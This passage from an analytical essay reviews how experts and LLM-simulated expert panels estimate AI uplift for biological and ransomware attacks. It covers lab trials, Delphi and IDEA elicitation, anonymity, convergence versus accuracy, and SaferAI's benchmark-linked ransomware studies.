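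An expert who is asked to estimate "the uplift from mid-2025 AI" could therefore cite a good study to support any answer from no effect to a factor of five.

### Newer models

The laboratory participants used models that AI companies have since replaced. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out whether people had failed because they lacked manual skill or because they got bad advice.

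In the DNA assembly task, participants first had to choose materials and a method on a computer and then do the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%.

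That figure may overstate novices' manual skill, since people who chose correctly were probably more capable in other ways. But much of the failure happened before the manual work began. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written requests less well. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

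Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got as far as requesting materials. By a rough calculation, if all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did. The share completing all three core tasks still couldn't have exceeded the 18% who produced the virus, unless AI had helped more with that as well. But it could have been well above the 7% that the panel, without this analysis, predicted for 2026.

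Real attackers might also get more out of AI than the participants did. In the METR post, Righetti notes that novices may be slow to learn how to use these systems, and that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. But the work was easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

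Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Righetti would like to see one every six months, and Active Site plans to repeat its own. Tests of the newer models without human participants are easier to find. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI systems interpret raw laboratory data, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpreting raw data is closer to laboratory work than answering exam questions, but the test includes no novices, so an expert would still have to guess how much the improvement would help a person working in a laboratory.

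## Do anonymity and feedback between rounds narrow disagreement?

After the laboratory trial, the forecasters learned its result and saw one another's predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell which narrowed their estimates. Delphi studies usually introduce no new result between rounds. Researchers tell the experts what the rest of the panel answered and why, then ask the same questions again. The answers tend to move closer together, which is misleading unless they also move closer to the truth.

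### The classical Delphi and the IDEA protocol

A classical Delphi has four steps:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons.
2. The researchers calculate the median and quartiles, and summarise the reasons without naming anyone.
3. Each expert compares this summary with their own answers and can revise them. Researchers often ask people outside the quartiles to explain themselves.
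4. The researchers repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing. They usually report the last median as the panel's answer.

The experts never meet. They don't know who gave which answer and may not know who else is on the panel, but the researchers know both.

In one of the earliest Delphi studies, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the highest answer was about twice the lowest. Some of the narrowing may have come from Dalkey and Helmer's choice of which facts to pass on between rounds. Nobody has been able to check whether the final answers were accurate.

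In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), the experts talk to each other. They first study the question and privately give an estimate, normally in the four-part form that Murray and colleagues used for cyber risks. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates under code names and leads a discussion about what the question means and why the answers differ. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the researchers combine the second estimates, often with a simple average.

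IDEA keeps estimates anonymous, but participants usually know who is speaking, so someone who argues at length that a risk is tiny has more or less revealed their estimate. But an expert can question a claim and get a reply within minutes, whereas in a classical Delphi the reply comes in the next round, if at all. A panel of nine, like the ransomware panel, can have this discussion in one call. A panel of hundreds would have to split into groups, and each group might settle on a different view.

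The methods also treat disagreement differently. Researchers often use a classical Delphi to reach consensus, and some end the rounds once they have it. IDEA doesn't require agreement, and the facilitator is supposed to tell the experts so.

### Why answers converge

Experts may converge because they learn from each other. One might know of a relevant accident or laboratory result that the others had missed. Feedback can also expose misreadings like those Righetti suspected among his respondents, and correcting one can remove a large disagreement that arose only because experts understood the question differently.

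Experts may also converge because few people like to give an outlying answer. Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a famous colleague, but an expert can still feel foolish on seeing that their answer is thirty times the median.

Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk of some attack at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. They receive no reasons, only the median, and in each new round everyone moves halfway towards it. (Halfway here means in ratio terms, so that an answer nine times the median becomes three times the median.)

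| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 0.55% | 0.41% |
| Upper quartile divided by lower | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Highest answer | 10% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

By the third round this panel looks close to consensus, though its members have learned nothing about attacks. If the true risk is 3%, one expert was right at the start, but by the end every estimate is below 0.75%.

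Moving towards the median is sometimes reasonable. If eight equally competent people have studied a question independently and disagree with you, you should probably change your mind somewhat. But the reason to do so is much weaker if all nine of you have read the same few test results, because the other eight answers contain little evidence that you didn't already have.

We can't tell from the final spread of answers whether experts learned from the feedback or conformed to the majority. It helps to know what the feedback contained, who changed their answers, and what reasons they gave. In the written comments from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, one person raised a rating because "Expert input clarified that pollution manifests at deployment", referring to the pollution of public information. This change sounds like learning. Another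 person noticed the majority view but resisted it, writing "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers picked these comments partly for clarity and variety, so they don't show how common either reaction was. People who gave in to the majority would also be unlikely to say so.

### Whether narrower answers are more accurate

To test whether Delphi improves accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the pooled answers of people who had no contact with each other. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that held an ordinary discussion, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence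 that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

In *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, or that its consensus came from sharing information. He thought the consensus came mainly from pressure to conform, conveyed by showing each member the group's statistics.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) supports part of Woudenberg's view. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime five times in a row. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds. These students' answers converged without the group becoming more accurate, and the students became more confident.

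These findings are compatible, because feedback improves a group's answer only if the people who are further from the truth move more. That often happens with factual questions, since someone who knows roughly how many people live in a city has good reason to hold firm while the guessers move. It isn't clear that anyone has comparable knowledge of the yearly risk of a biological attack, so the experts who hold firm may just be stubborn or have a public position to defend.

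Rowe and Wright's result is decent evidence for using feedback in general but weak evidence that it makes forecasts of AI uplift more accurate, because many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. A forecast of a laboratory result would be a better test, but the panel that predicted the laboratory trial did so in a single round, with no feedback.

A narrower spread that isn't more accurate also misleads readers, who take it as a sign of how much the experts know. A minister who is told that the middle half of a panel's estimates lies between 0.23% and 0.41% will plan differently from one who is told 0.1% to 1%. Publishing the first-round estimates next to the final ones would prevent this with little extra work.

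### The Delphi of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent Delphi study on these subjects. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all of them. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in "weapons & cyberattacks".

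For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, at least \$100 billion in financial loss, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, and another for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

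On average, the panel estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm under business as usual, and a 12% chance with pragmatic efforts. For a separate category, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the averages were 21.5% and 12%. The two categories overlap, so adding their figures would count some events twice.

The 95% interval around the 21% average, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how precisely the researchers know that average, not how much the experts disagreed. The experts' answers varied much more widely: by a rough calculation, an interval of that width from 84 people implies a standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) of nearly 30 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many experts gave answers close to zero and some gave very high ones.

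Some of that spread probably comes from the definition of a catastrophe. One expert objected that "Cyber attacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating". This expert put the threshold at \$20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the \$100 billion over five years, and concluded that attacks involving AI had already passed it. Anterola and colleagues put global damage from cybercrime at about \$500 billion a year, so on this reading a catastrophe is nearly certain even if AI plays a part in only a small share of attacks. An expert who pictured a single attack with a million deaths could reasonably have answered 1% while following the same instructions.

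The category also combines computer attacks with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and covers anyone from a lone amateur to a state. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of biological or cyber risk alone, and it can't be compared with the 0.3% from the 2025 biorisk survey. The researchers make a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% but referred to catastrophes with 800 million deaths.

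Delphi feedback should be good at clearing up such misunderstandings. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and could read the anonymous comments, which appeared below AI-written summaries. But to save time, the researchers also pre-filled the form with each expert's earlier answers. An expert who was in a hurry, or who agreed only mildly with the feedback, could leave everything unchanged. Answers would then converge less than in a study where people start again from a blank form, and an unchanged answer is weak evidence of how firmly someone holds it.

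The loss of 58 participants could instead have narrowed the spread, even if nobody changed an answer, if experts with unusual views were more likely to drop out. The paper gives the panel's combined distributions but doesn't track the spread of opinion from round to round. Its data are public, so someone could check by comparing the answers of the 214 who stayed across rounds.

Most experts gave overall scores close to "substantial" harm, the middle level, but they disagreed sharply about how likely the worst level was. The researchers attribute more of the disagreement to risks without historical records than to risks that have them, such as cybercrime, and write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements. As a next step, they suggest adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree design a test together.

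They also distinguish disagreement about who is vulnerable, which is mostly about facts, from disagreement about who is responsible, which is mostly about values. I think designers of uplift surveys should copy this distinction. More rounds could help resolve factual disagreement if someone on the panel has the facts, but they can't be expected to resolve disagreement about values. If answers to a values question converge anyway, conformity is the more likely explanation.

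### Anonymous to whom?

Researchers often call a survey anonymous without saying what is hidden from whom. An expert can be anonymous to the other panel members, to the public or to the researchers, and each kind of anonymity protects against different things.

Hiding panelists' names from each other limits the influence of status. A graduate student can contradict a professor, and a professor can change their mind without the other panelists noticing. But the experts also can't judge a claim by its source. "This step is easy" is more credible from someone who has done it than from someone who has only read about it, and panelists can't tell which kind of person wrote an unsigned comment.

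Withholding panellists' names from the public protects them from employers, journalists and colleagues outside the panel. A government official might be unable to say under their own name that a national programme is pointless, and an employee of an AI company might be unable to say that its product is dangerous.

Experts are rarely anonymous to the researchers, and repeated surveys would be much less useful if they were. If researchers can't link each expert's answers across rounds, they can't tell whether the spread narrowed because experts changed their estimates or because some dropped out. They also can't weight experts by their record, as Cooke's model requires. The Forecasting Research Institute could count how many people lowered their estimates after the laboratory trial only because it could match each person's two answers. Code numbers are enough to match answers, and someone other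 than the researchers can keep the list of names.

For *Anonymous answers*, staff at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, asked biosecurity experts whether recent advances in AI had changed their priorities. The experts were government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, all at least in the middle of their careers. Disagreements in the field can become contentious, so the staff offered to keep the experts' names from the public to help them speak candidly. They interviewed the experts separately, and the experts received no feedback from one another, so this wasn't a Delphi study.

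| | Other experts | Public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Delphi | See answers without names | Usually sees only group results | Know who answered what |
| IDEA protocol | Usually know who is in the group, but not whose estimate is whose | Usually sees only group results | Know who answered what |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | See answers and comments without names | Can read most participants' names, but not who gave which answer | Can link a person's answers across rounds |
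| 80,000 Hours | Had no contact during the interviews | Sees answers without names | Know who answered what |

The twelve published answers differ widely. One expert calls the idea that language models make dangerous biology more accessible "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another expects the knowledge barriers to fall faster than they had thought, and worries most that attackers could learn from AI systems which questions to ask. A third says work once expected to take decades, such as designing new pathogens, may become feasible in months or years. A fourth has heard for twenty years that some new technology would make everyone a potential bioterrorist. This expert finds the current discussion a little too alarmist but concedes that some of the AI tools may be very powerful.

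The interviews show that senior people hold both views, and some of the reasons why. Two of the experts who are relatively relaxed about chatbots are concerned about specialised AI tools for biological design, so either of them could give a high or a low answer to a question about "AI uplift" that didn't name the kind of system.

The anonymous answers 80,000 Hours collected can't show how common each view is, because it chose people it considered trustworthy and established, and nobody gave a probability. They also can't show that anonymity made anyone more candid without a comparison to similar people speaking under their own names. Some of these experts may say the same things in public.

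Anonymity also makes it harder for readers to judge the experts' answers. The expert who sees no threat in language models refers to the DNA screening "that we do", and wants the federal government to pay for better screening tools because companies can't afford them. The advice may be excellent, but without a name readers can't check whether the expert's employer would benefit. The experts' numbers also change between the four parts of the series, which protects their identities but prevents readers from comparing one person's answers across the parts to see whether they are consistent.

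The answers are also dated. One expert mentions Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, so that interview took place before July 2024. Another says you could use Google to find anything a language model can tell you. That claim is much harder to defend now, because novices in Zhang's study did several times better on written virology questions with newer models than with the internet alone.

### When the reasons have to stay secret

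Feedback works best when experts explain their estimates, but in biology a full explanation can be dangerous. If an expert's estimate is high because they see an easy way to cause an epidemic, the organisers don't want them to describe it to a large group of strangers.

The 2022 tournament's organisers therefore excluded questions about the worst engineered pathogens from the debates, which were meant to reduce disagreement. Experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold on one of those questions, the widest gap between the two groups.

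Organisers can share numbers without reasons, but this is a poor substitute for sharing both. An expert who answered 0.01% and learns that the median is 1% can't tell whether the others know of a method she doesn't, read the question differently or are more pessimistic. If she moves towards the median, she is trusting the others' judgment without being able to examine it, which is the part of a Delphi that most resembles social pressure.

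Secrecy can also prevent justified convergence. Some experts in Righetti's survey cited private tests that the others apparently hadn't seen. If those tests were sound, the others should have adjusted their estimates towards the results, but more rounds wouldn't have led them to do so while the results stayed private.

Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, consulted 13 biosecurity experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland through interviews, two rounds of anonymous surveys and two online workshops. Before the first workshop, the experts had two weeks to assess three invented attacks, including how hard each weapon would be to develop and release. They then discussed the attacks as a group and helped to write a fourth. Sabra and colleagues withhold the results of these assessments because the information could be hazardous. That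 is probably the right decision, but it means readers can't tell whether the experts agreed in the part of the study closest to an estimate of uplift.

A panel can debate some of the questions mostly without describing a weapon, including how many people would want to start an epidemic, how often laboratories have accidents and how many plots the police stop. The laboratory trial suggested that differences over novices' skill explain little of the disagreement about risk. If so, a good part of the remaining disagreement may concern subjects that experts can discuss openly, and organisers could restrict the technical questions while opening the others to debate.

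### Agreement in workshops and spread in surveys

Workshop reports tend to describe broad agreement, while surveys of the same field find estimates that differ by factors of a hundred. Besides using different panels, the researchers ask different questions and define agreement differently.

Sabra and colleagues use several grades of agreement for questions on a scale. Full consensus requires 75% of the experts to give the same answer, a "strong tendential consensus" requires 75% within two neighbouring points, and a "weak" one requires 75% within three. Twelve experts answered, mostly on five-point scales, so a weak tendential consensus needs nine of them within three neighbouring points. If all twelve answered a five-point question at random, they would reach at least the weak grade a little more than half the time, and at least the strong grade only about 6% of the time. On the few questions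 with a three-point scale, any set of answers meets the weak grade under the rule as written.

The researchers also removed questions from the second survey once the panel had reached consensus on them. This saves the experts' time, but the number of questions with consensus can't fall between rounds, because even a question that barely passed the threshold in the first round isn't asked again.

The panel agreed mostly on general points. The experts reached consensus that awareness of biological weapons is insufficient among experts, that regulation won't keep pace with the science, and that raising awareness is the best way to improve biosecurity, but not on how to raise it. They ranked natural outbreaks as their top concern and the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen as their lowest, although the study is about weapons made with synthetic biology. Someone who reads only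 the recommendations could easily think the panel considered such an attack likely.

People can support the same measure while disagreeing widely about the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interviews, an expert who thinks current AI poses significant biological risks and the one who sees no threat in language models both recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. One might put the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 0.01%, and a workshop report on screening would still record that they agree. That agreement may be all a government needs to decide whether to require screening, but it would also need their risk estimates to decide how much to spend.

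Researchers have used Delphi for both kinds of question. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used it for the harder kind in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, published in *Science*. They argued that nobody can analyse the security risks of biological research without first determining how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security, and called this sort of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, a modified Delphi with American biosecurity and biodefence experts, asked which principles and safeguards should govern laboratory research for biological defence. Experts could agree on much of this without agreeing on how likely an attack is.

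Even a study that records a spread of views can be summarised as if the experts agreed. The project page for the 272-expert Delphi, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that "Experts point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. But the paper explains that the researchers did not ask which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. Although some experts argued for regulation in their comments, the researchers drew the three implications themselves from the ratings. When the panel members chose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

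## How did security experts and simulated experts estimate AI's help to ransomware attacks?

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has run two small studies in which security experts gave numerical estimates of AI uplift. The first, a pilot published in March 2025, covered one step of one kind of attack, and the second, from December 2025, covered a whole ransomware attack. SaferAI then asked simulated experts the same questions, using language models prompted to answer as experts with given backgrounds. Both studies followed the IDEA protocol and tied every estimate to the hardest task an AI system could solve on a benchmark.

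### The pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware against a large company if it had an AI system's help. They gave the experts a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, and assumed in turn that each was the hardest the system could reliably solve. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest of the five tasks and five and a half hours on the hardest.

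Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. That left five who gave estimates for all five tasks. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

The pilot's appendix lists every answer before and after discussion. These are the averages for the five people, three in Group A and two in Group B:

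| Fastest human team | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 44.0% | 41.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

The groups nearly agreed about an AI system that could solve only the easiest task. For one that could solve the hardest, Group A's final estimates were 70% to 75%, while both members of Group B ended at 38%. Group A's estimated uplift over the baseline was more than three and a half times Group B's. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system able to solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than solving puzzles, so success at the puzzles is weak evidence of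 success in practice.

On the fourth task, discussion narrowed the spread of estimates within Group A but widened it across the panel. One member of Group A first answered 40%, closer to Group B's 32% and 35% than to the other two members' 55% and 60%, then moved to 55% after the group's discussion. That change raised the median of all five answers from 40% to 55%. The researchers had formed the groups by separating colleagues from the same organisation, not by the experts' views. If this expert had been in Group B, the median might well have gone down.

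The later "before" answers weren't independent either, because the experts had already discussed the earlier tasks. A member of Group B explained a first estimate for the hardest task with the words "From discussion, I think I should be anchoring more on" how realistic the challenge was. Five people are too few to establish how much of the gap came from the grouping, but the two arguments were simple enough that either group could have heard both. A joint discussion at the end would have shown whether the groups still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments.

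Discussion also cleared up at least one apparent misunderstanding. An expert who gave no answers after the second task first estimated 75% for the easiest task, then changed it to 30% five minutes later. Other ambiguities remained, and participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that participants were answering with slightly different assumptions.

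### Fifty estimates each

For the December study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company by a criminal group of moderate ability, rated three on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. It had ten risk factors, including the number of criminal groups, how often each attacks in a year, the chance of success at various steps, and the damage. The conditions for each factor were five tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. This made 50 estimates, each consisting of an answer to the four-part interval question and a written reason.

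The experts did all 50 alone, met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then did all 50 again. The process took weeks or months. The workload probably explains some of the 34 refusals. It also gave those who took part a reason to hurry, and they left about 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank.

The researchers tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the panel. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. This correlation is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the most distant guesses and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The expert with the lowest score was about as confident when far from the group's average as when close to it.

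A good expert can get a low score. Murray and colleagues point out that the measure treats the experts as equally informed, and that the whole panel could be far from the truth. An expert who has investigated dozens of ransomware cases should give confident estimates that are far from those of a badly informed group.

A high score can also come from scale alone, because answers in dollars have wider ranges and larger distances from the average than answers in percentages. Unless the researchers first convert the answers to comparable units, an expert could score well without thinking about disagreement at all. The variation between experts is a safer finding, and it means that equally wide ranges from different experts don't express the same degree of doubt.

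### Why quantities spread more than probabilities

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the growing spread partly reflects genuine uncertainty about what success at hard tasks implies for real attacks. They add that the contrast could simply result from arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 1 and a quantity has no upper limit.

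Real uncertainty about the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. The same people judged the same kind of task when they estimated probabilities, so if nobody knew what a hard puzzle meant, the probability estimates should have been spread out too. Experts may understand how AI improves a technical step better than how many more criminals it would attract. That is plausible for security specialists, whose work is mostly technical.

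The ceiling has a definite effect, but its size depends on the baseline. If a step succeeds 70% of the time without AI, no amount of help can raise that by more than a factor of 1.43, and two experts who both expect some uplift can't differ by more than that factor. If the baseline is 25%, they can differ by a factor of four. The pilot's baseline was 25%, and the five experts' final answers spread from a range of 25.5% to 28% on the easiest task to a range of 38% to 75% on the hardest. A probability can therefore spread out with difficulty if it has room. (The pilot's experts had split into two groups, though, and within each group the final answers stayed fairly close.)

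The researchers could settle this by converting the December probabilities to odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Answers of 90% and 98% look close, but odds have no upper limit, and the odds for these answers are 9 and 49. If the spread in odds also stayed flat as tasks got harder, the experts really did agree more about probabilities, but if it grew, the 100% limit on probabilities had obscured a disagreement.

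Either way, the ceiling reflects a real limit on risk as well as a defect of the answer format. An attack that succeeds 98% of the time does only 9% more expected damage than one that succeeds 90% of the time, so disagreement within that range hardly affects the risk. By contrast, if one expert thinks AI will multiply the number of attackers by ten and another thinks it will add none, their estimates of expected damage differ tenfold.

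### Answers that break the pattern

One expert estimated a risk factor at a third of the baseline supplied with the question. Murray and colleagues think the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert could also have disagreed with it. Suppose the supplied baseline is ten groups carrying out ransomware attacks, and an expert believes the true number is two and that AI would raise it to three. The expert's answer of three would look like a prediction that AI would cut the number of groups by 70%, when the expert actually expects a 50% increase. Asking experts for their own baseline, or directly for the change, would avoid the problem.

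Another expert gave the same estimate of one factor for all five tasks. This could reflect laziness or a considered view. For example, someone who thinks the supply of willing criminals limits the number of attacks has no reason to raise the estimate when AI gets better at such tasks.

Otherwise the experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues say this may be because the experts saw all five task descriptions at once. The pilot gives this some support. Its participants saw the tasks one at a time, in order of increasing difficulty, and some reported feeling inclined to raise their estimate each time. Yet two of the five lowered their estimates between the second task and the third, in one case from 45% to 40%, because they thought the skill the third task required would be of limited use for malware. The estimates should not have fallen, since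 a system whose hardest solvable task is the third can also solve the second. An expert who saw all five tasks together would notice the drop and correct it.

The steady rise in the December results is therefore weak evidence that harder benchmark tasks mean more risk, as it would be with any rising series of conditions. Estimates also rose faster with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks, but the researchers can't tell whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors it was used for or because their five BountyBench tasks happened to cover a wider range of difficulty.

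### What the discussion changed

The main text of the December study doesn't give separate first-round figures for the experts' estimates, so readers can't use it to measure the workshop's effect. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) has since published some of those figures. It used the experts' worksheets from both rounds to compare the nine people with language models. In a revised version of the paper, its measure of spread for the human panel falls by about a quarter, from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second.

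That is much less convergence than in the early Delphi studies, which is consistent with a protocol in which experts are told they needn't agree. The amount of convergence doesn't show whether the answers got better. The published figures for single questions are also hard to compare across rounds. For an AI system that could solve the hardest task, the first-round average for the number of criminal groups was 52, and the second-round median was 30. An average and a median can differ that much within a single round, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the experts greatly changed their estimates.

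The worksheets also show that the experts' reasons explain little of the variation in their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort 1,862 written reasons, from people and from simulated experts, by the kind of argument they contained. The panel and question an answer belonged to accounted for 27.1% of the variation in estimated uplift. Adding eleven kinds of argument as predictors raised this to 28.9%. Two experts can both write that police pressure limits the number of attackers but have quite different limits in mind.

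### Five personas

SaferAI had nine risk scenarios but only enough experts for one, a ransomware scenario that nine people assessed. It tried simulated experts on the same scenario, then relied on them for the other eight. The researchers wrote five personas, which are descriptions of security specialists with different backgrounds, and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.5 along with the baseline and the benchmark task. They used a single round because a second one hadn't noticeably changed the quality of the estimates, and had one human expert check all the results for implausible values.

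The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but both panels started from the same supplied baselines and had the same ceiling, so there wasn't much room to differ. Quantity estimates had more room to differ, and the simulated ones were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated panel did.

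The personas also agreed with one another more than the nine people did. The personas' estimates rose less steadily with difficulty, and they sometimes gave a harder task a lower uplift than an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant a task was, or may even have judged difficulty better than they did when ranking the tasks. But according to the prompt, the imagined system could also solve every easier task, so a lower estimate for a harder task is a mistake however the tasks are ranked.

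Another fault affects the results for the scenarios that no human panel estimated. In two of the nine, espionage by a top state and ransomware against large companies, the model shows current AI making attacks less harmful. The written reasons mention that AI tools can mislead attackers or slow them down. The researchers also found that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess goes up. They calculated the average of a quantity as

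$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the baseline for some kind of damage has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest of 100. Its average is 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes things worse might raise the most likely value to 12 and give a range of 6 to 18. The average is now 12, so the model records AI as having halved the damage.

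Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. I also wouldn't base decisions on the direction of the effect in the two scenarios where AI appears to help the defender.

### Testing simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether simulated panels deserve any trust. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's December study, so their test isn't an outside check. They gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 five personas each and ran two rounds, with a simulated moderator summarising the first.

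Nobody knows the true figures for AI-assisted ransomware, so the researchers tested the panels on benchmark scores, which are known. They took tables of AI systems' scores on Cybench, BountyBench and a third security benchmark, CyberGym, removed one score at a time, and had the panels estimate it from the remaining scores and a description of each system. The correlation between estimated and true scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 in the February 2026 version of the paper and from 0.91 to 0.98 in the revised version.

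They also checked whether the models had just memorised the scores. When asked for Cybench scores with no other information, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. In the full test, both were off by less than 5 points.

How much skill this took varied by benchmark. On Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative when the researchers hid the names and descriptions, and above 0.85 when they restored them, so the panels were using that information well. On BountyBench, it was already about 0.82 with everything hidden, because anyone could use the patterns in a three-column table to fill in the missing scores. On the other two benchmarks, the comparison with simple averages doesn't test skill. The higher the removed score, the lower the average of the rest, so that average always has a correlation of exactly −1 with the missing scores.

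The tests are good evidence that language models can fill in missing benchmark results. Estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware if AI got better is a different skill, so the tests have the same weakness as the test questions in Cooke's model.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with people. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 percentage points from Group A's on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. They present this as a sign that the simulated panel's estimates reflect something real. But someone who knew nothing about malware and answered 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% to the five questions would have been about 3.5 points from Group A. I picked those numbers with hindsight, though they are also close to what a person might guess with little thought after being told that the baseline is 25% and the tasks get harder.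 The models differed most from the people on the third task, with estimates of 51% to 61% against 30% to 39%, and the steadily rising guesses are also too high there.

### Does agreement between copies mean anything?

The nine-expert study is a harder test, because its quantities have no ceiling. These are the second-round medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest task:

| | Baseline | Nine experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
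|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The simulated panel's estimates were slightly more conservative than the human panel's when it used GPT-5.1, but with Opus 4.1 it estimated thirteen times as many attacks as the human panel. SaferAI's finding that simulated experts are conservative may therefore be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the way it was prompted.

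The choice of personas affects the estimates far less than the choice of model. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security-specialist personas with five identical superforecasters, the estimates on the pilot's questions moved by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. A survey designer who ran five personas on only one of these models would get a narrow range of estimates and would not see that another model gave an answer many times higher or lower.

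There is a standard formula for how much a panel gains from its size when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If any two of *k* experts have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is only as good as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

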